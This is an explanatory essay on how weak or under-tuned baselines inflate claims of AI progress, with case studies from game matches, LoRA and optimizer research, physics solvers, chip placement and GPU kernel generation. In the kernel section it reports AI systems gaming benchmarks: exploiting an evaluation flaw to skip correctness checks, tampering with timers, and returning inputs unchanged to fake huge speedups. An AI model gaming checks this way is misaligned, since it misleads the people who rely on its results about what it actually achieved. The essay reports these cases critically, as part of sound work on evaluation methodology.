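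OpenAI Five had some interface advantages too. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250. It received all the available information at once, while people have to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues did not think these differences significantly biased the comparison, but they did not test a version with a restricted view to check.

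Irpan found that OG ranked about 11th in the world at that point, based on tournament results. He didn't think this mattered much, because OpenAI Five had also beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private and could probably have caught up with the best teams by training for longer. OpenAI later retrained the system from scratch with its final settings, and the new version won more than 98% of its games against the one that had beaten OG, which supports his view that more training would have helped.

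OpenAI's system did beat the world champions, as claimed, but in a narrower version of the game than the one in which they had won their title. OpenAI retired the system from competition without extending it to the full game.

### An opponent nobody has studied

Most of these objections do not apply to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's machine played ordinary chess at tournament speed against the strongest opponent available. The main complaint was about preparation.

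Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* explains why preparation mattered. Kasparov lost the opening game of his first full match against Deep Blue, in 1996. He then studied how the machine played, found weaknesses, and won three and drew two of the remaining five games. Most observers thought his advantage would have kept growing in a longer match.

Before the 1997 rematch, IBM's team prepared in secret. It roughly doubled Deep Blue's speed and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work on its chess knowledge. A smaller version played exhibition games, but outsiders knew little about the new machine. Kasparov's own games were public, and anyone could buy hundreds of thousands of grandmaster games on CD. *Man vs Machine*, on Kasparov's website, adds that IBM's staff reprogrammed Deep Blue between games, which would have made it harder for him to use what he had learned from the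 previous game.

Kasparov won the first game but lost the match 3½–2½. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* records that he demanded another match and that IBM declined and retired the machine.

IBM was right that Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in a match, but six games were too few to show that it was the better player. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, with a rough 95% interval from 140 points behind to 310 ahead. Kasparov also resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed to be a draw. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Later chess programs clearly surpassed human players, but Deep Blue never played again.

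A longer match would have narrowed the interval, but statistical noise is only part of the problem with a machine's first match. A leading professional's record includes games against rivals who have spent years studying how that person plays, while a new machine's record includes only games against opponents unfamiliar with its play. If the machine has a weakness that takes time to find, its early results will be better than its later ones, even if its play doesn't change.

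Suppose a program wins 90% of its games against newcomers, but an opponent who has played it ten times finds a tactic that cuts its win rate to 40%. In a five-game match, it will probably win four or five. Over 50 games against one opponent, it will win on average nine of the first ten and 16 of the other 40, which is half overall. Testing it against a thousand newcomers for five games each would give a precise estimate of 90% and never reveal the weakness.

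Several of these matches worked like the five-game version. AlphaStar's professional opponents faced a different agent in every game, so they could not learn one opponent's habits even within a match. On Battle.net, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts. This was a sensible way to measure its ordinary strength, since people might play differently if they knew they were facing a machine, but it also stopped them from preparing. Players identified an earlier version after 50 games, and DeepMind ended that part of the test. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up under repeated play. In replays that players believed to be of AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw it trap itself in its own base with its buildings and persist with failing tactics. MaNa said in a comment DeepMind published with the results that he could "still spot some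 of the system's weaknesses".

An earlier OpenAI program that played Dota 2 one-on-one beat several professionals, but when OpenAI let visitors to a tournament try it, they found odd strategies that worked against it. OpenAI therefore opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days after the OG match, partly to find out whether anyone could beat it reliably.

OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Many players gave up when they were losing, some as soon as the heroes had been chosen. Leaving out every abandoned game lowers the figure only to 99.0%.

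The average could still hide a weakness that a few teams had discovered. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 won at least once, for a total of 42 wins. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that a single team won ten of those games. This suggests that at least one team had found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly, although a very strong team might also have won ten games through skill alone.

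These public games are better evidence than the OG match that OpenAI Five was hard to exploit, at least with 17 heroes. But most of the players were not professionals, and they had only four days. After the loss, OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, said his team would surely win at least one game out of five, and with 50 games would start winning "very very reliably". OpenAI never arranged such a series, so his prediction remains untested.

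## Baselines tuned less than the new method

In most machine learning papers the baseline is another method rather than a person, and researchers can often strengthen it just by looking for better settings. If they tune their own method more thoroughly, they can measure a large gap between two equally good methods.

### How extra trials create a gap

In a tuning search, a researcher trains a model with different settings in each trial and keeps the best score. That score tends to rise with the number of trials, and in *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) calculated how much it rises.

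Suppose the settings are random, so that every trial's score V is an independent draw from one distribution. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n scores are below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

**E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n)**

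where the sum runs over all possible scores. If a method scores 70, 72 or 74 with equal probability, one trial gives 72 on average. With two trials, the best is 70 with probability 1/9, 72 with probability 3/9 and 74 with probability 5/9, for an average of 72.9.

For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected best rises like this:

| Trials | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
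|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in points above the average | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Two identical methods will therefore differ by 2.5 points on average if one gets a hundred trials and the other gets one, and the whole difference is baseline shortfall. The first ten trials account for 1.5 of the 2.5 points, so giving the baseline even ten trials removes most of the difference.

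How to interpret those 2.5 points depends on why the scores vary. If some settings really are better, the tuned model will keep its lead on new data, but that lead comes from the search over settings, not from the method. If the scores vary by luck, for example because of the random starting weights, the lead will disappear on new data.

In practice nobody knows the true distribution, so Dodge and colleagues used the observed trials instead. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased, usually downward, and derived an unbiased one. For example, after three trials that scored 70, 72 and 74, the original formula puts the expected best of three at 73.3, below the actual best of 74, because it allows the same trial to count more than once.

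The formula can also show how much tuning a published score probably took. Dodge and colleagues retuned BiDAF, a question-answering model, and needed 55 trials, or about 18 days on a graphics processor, before the expected best score matched the published result. The original paper reported no tuning budget. BiDAF's developers may have needed fewer trials because they knew the model well, but a rival who ran only one or two trials would have had a weak baseline.

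### Settings copied from somewhere else

The easiest shortcut is to run the baseline on default settings or on settings from an earlier paper. This has been common in research on LoRA, a method that adapts a large language model by training a small set of added weights. Researchers have proposed many improved versions of LoRA, one with a reported gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions. Lee, Ko and colleagues found in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) that 46 of 64 papers on such versions gave results at only one learning rate, the setting that controls how far the weights move at each training step.

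Lee and colleagues then tuned plain LoRA and nine of its successors separately, on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The best scores of all ten were within 1 to 2% of each other. On the smallest model, with one common configuration, the best scores on math problems were within 0.84 points of each other. The methods reached those scores at different learning rates. The best rate for plain LoRA was ten times the best rate for PiSSA, one of the newer versions, so a test at a single rate could favor either.

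*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows that comparing methods at only one learning rate can exaggerate a new method's advantage. At a rate of one millionth, the lowest of the eight tested, a version called LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on a set of math problems, about 11 points above plain LoRA's 52.82. LoRA-GA's initial gradients, the signals that drive each update, are about 100 times larger than plain LoRA's, so it can still learn at a rate that is far too low for plain LoRA. Across all eight rates, plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most of the newer versions.

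Researchers have known about under-tuned baselines for years. In 2017, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom showed that a standard LSTM, then a common network for modeling language, beat newer designs when all were tuned with equal care. Henderson and colleagues (2018) found that results in reinforcement learning depended heavily on settings and random seeds. Musgrave and colleagues (2020) found that years of reported gains in metric learning, which trains networks to judge similarity, were marginal at best.

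Melis's LSTM had 1,500 rounds of tuning, so anyone who compares a new method with it may have the opposite problem, a baseline tuned more than the new method. Dodge and colleagues point out that when the new method has a smaller budget, the comparison is conclusive only if the new method wins. If it loses, the cause could be the method or the budget.

### Optimizers that promised to halve training

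An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. AdamW has long been the standard one for language models, and many papers have claimed that their new optimizer trains 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of the alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW.

They trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the standard amount of text for each size. For every optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss (the model's prediction error) by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. To measure speedup, they estimated how much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss and divided that by the amount the new optimizer used.

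Wen and colleagues found that other optimizers were at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones reached that speedup at 0.1 billion parameters, but it fell to about 1.3 times at around half a billion and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Many earlier papers that claimed faster optimizers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues raised only that setting on a small model, AdamW became up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of those the earlier papers had claimed.

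| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Re-measured | AdamW in the original comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | None of note below 0.5 billion parameters | Low learning rate |
| MARS | 2× | Under 1.2× on average for optimizers of its type | Similar to Sophia's |
| Muon | 2× in one study | Up to 1.4×, falling to 1.1× | Low learning rate, and some models compared before training was complete |
| SOAP | 1.4× | 1.2 to 1.3× at 0.3 to 0.5 billion parameters | Tuned separately |

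The SOAP paper was among the few that tuned AdamW independently, and its claim came closest to the new measurement. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made higher rates unstable. AdamW was therefore tuned for a flawed setup, a problem that readers would have missed if they checked only whether the baseline had been tuned.

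Optimizers can need different settings, so using identical settings for both does not make a comparison fair. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, works best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. Stopping both runs early can also mislead, because training normally ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate, during which the optimizer that was behind can overtake the other.

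### Was the new optimizer undertuned?

Wen and colleagues did not fully tune the new optimizers at 1.2 billion parameters, but extrapolated the settings from smaller models. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that poorly chosen settings for larger models probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo use the structure of a whole weight matrix to compute each update, and their best learning rates change with model size differently from AdamW's. With corrected scaling rules, all three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but their advantage quickly vanished as the models grew when the rules were wrong.

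Small errors in the settings matter because loss falls slowly as computing increases. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computing needed to reach it. In Wen and colleagues' tests at 1.2 billion parameters, SOAP finished well behind AdamW on the smallest amount of text, with a loss of 2.940 against 2.905, but slightly ahead on every larger amount. Badly extrapolated settings would explain the reversal.

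Later work also supports a lasting advantage for Muon. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) found that AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as much text as Muon across most of the training lengths it tested. Muon is therefore a real improvement at equal data, though these studies put the gain below the claimed factor of two.

Which method wins can depend on whether the comparison allows equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) tried 23 settings each for the optimizers Muon and AdamW, then compared the best ones over five pairs of runs on each of four tasks. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal training time, Muon still won on the two image tasks, but AdamW won on both language tasks, where its average loss over the run was 3 to 7% lower.

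Comparing the optimizers by time changed the result because Muon processed data at only 34 to 47% of AdamW's speed. This ranking probably does not apply to large models, because the language models tested had at most 34 million parameters and the researchers used a basic version of Muon on one processor. Wen and colleagues cite work in which a good implementation kept Muon's overhead per step below 10%.

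### Baselines that were only meant as examples

A baseline can also become weak through reuse. The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations for testing networks that predict how a system will evolve. The paper introducing it reports scores for four networks, trained with little or no tuning for at most 12 hours per run, and describes the scores as illustrative. Later papers treated these scores as serious baselines.

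In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) retuned one of the four baselines, the TFNO, which represents physical fields as combinations of waves. They tried tens of configurations per task, kept the 12-hour limit for each run and gave the network one past state of the simulation, whereas the original had received up to four. On 15 of 17 tasks, the tuned network beat the published scores of both the TFNO and its close relative, the FNO. The improvement ranged from almost nothing to a factor of more than 75.

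In the most extreme case, a simulation of two fluids mixing, all four published networks had errors above 10 on a scale where always predicting the average gives 1. The tuned network's error was 0.13. A new method with an error of 1.5 would have looked more than six times better than the published networks, even though it did worse than always predicting the average.

Seven of the tuned runs were still improving when they reached the 12-hour limit. Pincha and colleagues repeated the search on one of these tasks with 36 hours per run. The longer runs favored a larger network and a slower learning rate, and the error fell by a further factor of 4.7. A short time limit therefore affects which configuration looks best as well as how much each run improves.

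One of the researchers, Anima Anandkumar, helped invent the FNO, so the team had an interest in raising its scores. They ran each final configuration only once, which makes the small differences unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain improvements of tenfold or more. They warn against concluding that the TFNO is better than the other two published networks, because nobody has tuned those two the same way.

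### A time limit that only one side obeyed

AutoML programs automatically choose and tune a model for a given table of data. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, compared their own program, Orcetra, with two established ones, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 513 datasets. Each program had a nominal limit of 60 seconds. Orcetra won on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%.

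Orcetra checked the elapsed time before starting each new candidate model but never interrupted a model already running. It used a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. It also chose its final model based on scores on the test data, while FLAML and AutoGluon used that data only once, at the end.

Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins on these fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer had a statistically significant lead over either rival. They also scored the same searches both ways on 104 datasets to isolate the effect of choosing by test score, which accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the drop. They attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal compute.

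That last step is an inference, and one of the paper's results doesn't fit it well. In an earlier test with a 30-second limit, Orcetra and FLAML used almost the same median time, yet Orcetra still won on 78.4% of the datasets. In the corrected test, Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62. Choosing by test score may have mattered more in the earlier test, or something else may have helped Orcetra.

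A repeat of the 131 numerical prediction tasks gives clearer evidence that time limits affect the comparison. Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91 after Zhang and Zhao added a feature to it, but the gain came mostly from weaker baselines. The feature was never part of a winning model, and Orcetra's scores were unchanged on 117 of the tasks. The computer was busier during the repeat, so FLAML and AutoGluon, which largely kept to their time limits, tried fewer models, while Orcetra ran for longer.

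### Tuning on the test set

Researchers normally choose settings on one part of the data, the validation set, and keep a separate test set for the final score. Textbooks treat choosing settings by their test scores as a serious error. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured how much harm it does.

Researchers trained 36,000 models across five image and language benchmarks. For each of eight network designs per benchmark, they ran 30 searches of 30 random settings and selected the best model from each search twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Selecting by test score raised the reported accuracy by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, and by about 0.7 to 1.6 points on two smaller benchmarks. These increases were usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The rankings of the eight designs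 stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places.

The effect is small because the two sets often agree on which settings are best. On CIFAR-10, both selection methods picked the same model in almost half of the searches. Zhang and Zhao found a similarly small effect. For a large number of trials K and random errors of size σ, the expected best score is at most about σ√(2 ln K) above the average. For Orcetra, this formula predicted up to 1.30 points of inflation, but they measured 0.27. All the candidates are tested on the same examples, so an easy set raises all their scores together, which leaves smaller random differences between them for the search to exploit.

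These results suggest that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless when everyone does it, but it matters more when only one side does. On MRPC, where models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, DistilBERT came last of eight models with 81.33%. Choosing its settings by test score raised this to 82.71%, enough for sixth place if the other models had not been tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues also note that they used only random search, and that search methods that learn from each result could inflate scores more. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that reporting the winning score from a search over prompts could change whether a tuned prompt seemed better than the default.

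The study also provides little evidence about unequal tuning budgets, because every design got 30 trials. A researcher can follow the validation rule and still run 100 trials for the new method and only one for the baseline.

### Is being easy to tune a merit?

Working well without much tuning can be a real advantage, because many users can run only a few tuning trials and the best score after a thousand is irrelevant to them. Dodge and colleagues tuned two programs that sort movie reviews by sentiment, a simple statistical model and a neural network. The simple model was better on average with fewer than ten trials, and the network was better with more.

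Muon's advantage over AdamW also seems to depend on how much each is tuned. Akhtar and colleagues estimated how far each optimizer would fall short of its own best result if someone tried only some of the 23 candidate settings. With one random setting, the average loss over training was 13.7% above the best for Muon and 7.5% above it for AdamW. With five, it was 1.7% above for Muon and 0.4% for AdamW. Muon's advantage at equal data was only 3 to 4% on the language tasks, so a rough calculation puts AdamW slightly ahead there after one trial and Muon ahead after five. The exact crossover is uncertain because the shortfalls are averages over all four tasks and come from shorter runs.

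The objection is therefore sound, but it supports the claim that the new method is easier to tune, which is different from the usual one. To show this, researchers have to give both methods the same small tuning budget. Tuning the new method at length while leaving the old one on its defaults doesn't show which is easier to tune.

Even an equal number of trials may not be entirely fair. Dodge and colleagues point out that people already know where to look for good settings for a popular method, and that the work this saves is hard to measure. That knowledge helps AdamW in a short search. Users benefit from this today, but a newer method could gain the same advantage as people learn to use it.

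Ease of tuning also matters less when tuning takes little compute. LoRA-GA's 11-point lead at a very low learning rate would help someone who could try only that rate. Going by Lee and colleagues' results, a search over learning rates would remove nearly all of that lead.

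## Comparisons with established non-AI methods

The optimizer studies measured progress as a speedup, and researchers use the same measure when they claim that an AI system beats a conventional program. A speedup is the new method's speed divided by the baseline's, and whoever makes the claim chooses the baseline. Speedups have no upper limit, unlike test scores that are capped at 100%. If the baseline runs a hundred times slower than it needs to, the reported speedup is a hundred times too large.

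### Two rules for a fair speedup

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary over space and time. A conventional solver divides space into a grid and computes the solution step by step. A neural network can learn from earlier simulations to predict the solution, possibly faster. McGreivy and Hakim's rules for a comparison are that the two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and that the conventional method must be efficient for the problem.

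The equal-accuracy rule matters because a conventional solver can run faster by giving up accuracy. For example, making the grid for a two-dimensional flow four times coarser in each direction leaves a sixteenth as many cells, and the solver usually needs about a quarter as many time steps, so the work falls by a factor of about 64. Someone who ignored the lost accuracy could report this as a 64-fold speedup, even though the solver is the same.

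In many articles, researchers similarly used a very accurate solver to generate training data, trained a network to approximate it, and then compared the two running times. In one of McGreivy and Hakim's examples, Um and colleagues reported a 68-fold speedup for a network-assisted simulation with an average error of 0.13. They had compared it with the reference simulation, whose error is zero by definition. A coarser conventional simulation that needed less computation already had an error of 0.167, so a slightly finer one might have matched the network's accuracy with a fraction of the reference's computation.

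A comparison can follow the equal-accuracy rule and still use a weak baseline. Kochkov and colleagues compared their network-assisted solver with a finite-volume method, a common general-purpose approach to fluid flow, and found their solver 40 to 80 times faster at the same accuracy. But a pseudo-spectral method, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, suits that problem much better. McGreivy and Hakim found that the pseudo-spectral method was more than 80 times faster than the finite-volume code on a graphics processor, so the network-assisted solver was slightly slower than the best conventional option. Kochkov's group later ran a similar comparison and got the same result.

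### Sixty of 76 articles

To find out how common these problems were, McGreivy and Hakim searched the publications of every researcher they knew of in the area, then every article that cited either of two key papers. They collected 358 candidates, of which 82 used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a conventional method's. Of those 82, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

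McGreivy and Hakim judged the main claim of each of the 76 articles, giving it the benefit of the doubt. Sixty articles (79%) broke at least one rule, two possibly did, and 14 seemed fair. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. Judging whether a baseline is efficient takes expertise and some discretion, so they emailed every article's authors and changed six verdicts after the replies. Fifteen authors replied, and six of them disagreed with the assessment.

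Most of the failures did not depend on expert opinion about solvers. Of the 60 failing articles, McGreivy and Hakim faulted at most 25 under the efficient-baseline rule, so at least 35 broke only the equal-accuracy rule.

They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines:

| Original article | Reported result for the AI method | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (Fourier neural operator) | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
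| Lu and colleagues | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Kochkov and colleagues | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Faster (2 to 3 times) | 1,000 times slower |
| Tang and colleagues | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The AI method lost in seven of the ten repeats, and in nine of the ten the new baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the old one. Even the sevenfold lead in the first row comes from comparing a network on a graphics processor with a conventional solver on a laptop's main processor. Seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles about simple one- and two-dimensional problems, where conventional methods are at their best.

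### Missing negative results

Readers who discounted every weak comparison would still overestimate progress if researchers left out their failures. In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, McGreivy and Hakim found that 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. Three of the 76 articles compared the AI method with a strong baseline in the main text but cited a weaker one in the abstract.

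McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers generally know to be much slower than conventional solvers for this kind of problem. Only five reported the relative speed in the abstract, and only seven reported it at all. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a conventional solver, 61 reported it in the abstract. This contrast exaggerates the bias, because only the group of 76 was restricted to articles that compared speeds. The 53 omissions still suggest bias, because the researchers had generated their own reference data with a conventional solver and must have known roughly how long it took.

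### The same rules applied to structural design

Topology optimization means deciding where to put material in a structure so that it is, for example, as stiff as possible for its weight. Yang and Wang (2026) adapted McGreivy and Hakim's rules to this field in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*. From a random sample they obtained 57 readable articles, 28 of which made a speed claim. Two language models checked each article independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Yang and Wang found that 8 of the 28 claims (29%, 95% interval 13 to 49%) used a weak baseline.

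The reviews of topology optimization and fluid dynamics used different standards for solver efficiency, so their results do not show that topology optimization has a much smaller problem. Yang and Wang required stated or measured evidence that a solver was inefficient, so no claim failed on that ground, and all eight failures involved designs of unequal quality. Even an article that never named its solver passed. The models could not judge the solver's efficiency for 15 of the 28 claims, and only two claims passed on positive evidence of efficiency. McGreivy and Hakim could fail a baseline for using a type of method that they considered much too slow for the equation.

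The gap between the fields could be small on the equal-accuracy rule alone. At least 35 of the 76 fluid articles (46%) broke that rule, a share within the topology audit's interval. But the true share for fluids could be much higher, because some of the other 25 articles may have broken both rules.

The audit's result also depends on who judged the claims. When Yang and Wang reviewed the verdicts themselves, they counted 11 failures instead of 8. Two OpenAI models, each working from its own list of speed claims, found unequal quality in 14 of 38 and 21 of 32. If doubtful cases count as failures, the original rate rises from 29% to 86%. The 29% is therefore closer to the rate of demonstrable violations than to an estimate of how many baselines were weak.

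Yang and Wang learned more about solver efficiency by running code. They tested OAT, an AI model that generates designs, against conventional software on a 256-by-256 grid and corrected one part of the comparison at a time:

| Comparison | OAT's speedup | Reduction from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Published running times | 134 | |
| Both original programs on the same computer | 78.6 | 1.7-fold |
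| Same conventional algorithm with an efficient solver | 18.6 | 4.2-fold |
| Conventional program timed only until its design is as good as OAT's | 3.47 | 5.4-fold |

Errors in a speedup multiply, so three moderate corrections turned 134 into 3.47. Other ways of matching quality gave speedups between 1.5 and 3.5.

The corrected comparison may be somewhat unfair to OAT. Yang and Wang determined when the conventional design became good enough only after the runs had finished, but a user would not know when to stop. On two of the five test problems, the conventional program did not match OAT's design within its 150-step limit. Yang and Wang also wrote the conventional code for their own graphics card, but ran OAT without the batching and compilation that its standard script uses.

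Yang and Wang's other tests had mixed results. A second AI method, HGTO, took 2 to 6.5 times as long as efficient conventional code to reach the same quality on all six problems. The reported speedup of a network that estimates how well materials conduct heat fell from at least 2,280 times to 3.6 times. One design generator remained more than 16,000 times faster than the conventional method, but that method ran over 4,600 structural analyses per design, and Yang and Wang did not look for a more efficient algorithm.

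### When training pays for itself

A network can be faster per simulation and still waste time overall, because someone has to generate its training data and train it first. Let C be the total time this takes, t the baseline's time per problem at equal accuracy, and s the speedup. Each use saves t − t/s, so the number of uses needed to recover the cost is

**N = C / (t · (1 − 1/s))**

Suppose preparation takes 100 hours, the network needs 0.1 seconds per problem and the baseline needs 10 seconds. The network saves enough time to make up for the preparation after about 36,000 uses. If a better baseline needs only 0.2 seconds, the network is still twice as fast but needs 3.6 million uses to make up for the preparation. For OAT on the larger grid, Yang and Wang put the break-even point at no more than 5.3 million designs.

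### Code that beats a poor first draft

Language models now write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor. In *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026), AI agents improved such code, and their best kernel was 10.6 times faster than a naive first draft but 2.03 times faster than the sensible version from which the search started. Comparing the same kernel with the naive draft therefore made the reported speedup about five times larger.

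PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, is a harder baseline. Chen had an inexpensive model make one attempt at each of 100 tasks from KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing problems. It produced 51 genuine, correct kernels, with a median speed 1.0001 times that of PyTorch, which is almost no gain. Another two appeared to be 61,000 times faster, but they returned their input unchanged, which happened to be the right answer for the test data.

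The best-known correction in this area involves the AI CUDA Engineer, a system from the company Sakana AI. In February 2025, Sakana announced that the system had found kernels with speedups "as high as 10—100x", as Import AI (2025) reported. Outsiders could not confirm the gains. Sakana then admitted that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid some correctness checks, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. When *EvoEngineer* (2025) retested the kernels Sakana had released, the median speedup fell from 1.13 to 0.82, so the typical kernel was slower than the original code. A new run of the method with the flaw fixed reached 1.10.

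Chen attributes another drop in average speedup, from 3.13 to 1.49, to the same exploit, but those figures come from a later experiment by Sakana's own researchers. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13. The average fell to 1.49 when they removed the tasks they considered flawed.

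Lange and colleagues removed roughly 90 tasks from KernelBench, more than 80% of which a language model had flagged for an inefficient baseline. One task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row. The reference code did not use this shortcut, so a kernel that did was 51 times faster. The kernel gave correct answers, but a programmer could have got much of the same gain by rewriting the reference code. Weak baselines therefore probably explain much of the fall, although other removed tasks had different faults, such as outputs that hardly varied. Lange and colleagues dropped the flawed tasks instead of repairing them, so they did not measure how better baselines would change the results.

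*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) avoids choosing a rival program by measuring how close a kernel comes to the hardware's physical limits. This provides a fixed point of comparison but doesn't prevent cheating. The benchmark's checks rejected 14.5% of the kernels that AI agents submitted, for tricks such as tampering with the timer or computing at lower precision than the task required.

### Google's chip layouts

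In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI method could lay out parts of a computer chip in under six hours, with results "superior or comparable" to human experts' on all key measures. The task, called macro placement, is to arrange large components such as memory blocks so that the wires are short and signals arrive on time. Google's system, later named AlphaChip, places the blocks one by one. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying many layouts and getting a reward for good ones. The reward is based on a "proxy cost", a quick estimate that combines wire length, crowding and congestion.

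*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier report on AlphaChip, compared the method with human designers, a program called RePlAce and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer harmful ones over time. In 2022 a different group at Google argued that the annealing baseline was weak and that a properly implemented version beat AlphaChip.

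Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) then tested Google's released code and also found that annealing and human experts did better. In a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Igor Markov re-evaluated the *Nature* claims by cross-checking these two critical studies.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, three of AlphaChip's developers, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), replied that Cheng's team had not run the method properly. They said the team had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip is trained on other chip designs before it lays out a new one. According to them, the team had also used a twentieth as many processes to collect training experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested the method on outdated chips. They added that Markov had not disclosed that he co-authored one of the papers under review.

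The technical objections were serious. If AlphaChip's main advantage is that it learns from earlier designs, a test without pre-training can't measure that advantage. The critics could partly answer this objection, because Google had written in its own 2022 notes that training from scratch gave results as good as those in the paper. But the critics used only 26 experience-gathering processes, compared with Google's 512, so their replication could have underestimated the AI method, just as a weak baseline underestimates a conventional one.

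Cheng and colleagues addressed most of this in a revised version of their study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which covers the dispute up to November 2025. They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, used 256 experience-gathering processes, trained for twice the recommended number of rounds and added modern chip designs. On Google's one public test design, their AlphaChip runs achieved a proxy cost (lower is better) of 0.761, compared with 0.787 in Google's own published run, which is good evidence that they were now running AlphaChip correctly. Their improved annealing program scored 0.750, better than either AlphaChip result.

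The results for a larger design, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, show how much pre-training mattered:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length after full layout | Computing, in processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 896 |
| Commercial layout program | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 2.6 |
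| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | – |

Pre-training shortened the wires by 31%, so Goldie and colleagues were right that leaving it out could badly weaken the method. But pre-trained AlphaChip still didn't beat the baselines. Across nine test cases, annealing produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven and a lower proxy cost in six, while AlphaChip did better on signal timing in six. A version of AlphaChip had the lowest proxy cost in three cases, all variants of the largest design, but the commercial program produced shorter wires in those cases.

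The table also shows that proxy cost poorly predicts the quality of the finished chip. The human layout had the worst proxy cost but the second-shortest wires. In 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.40 between proxy cost and final wire length, and almost none between proxy cost and timing. A better proxy cost, for either side, may therefore be weak evidence of a better chip.

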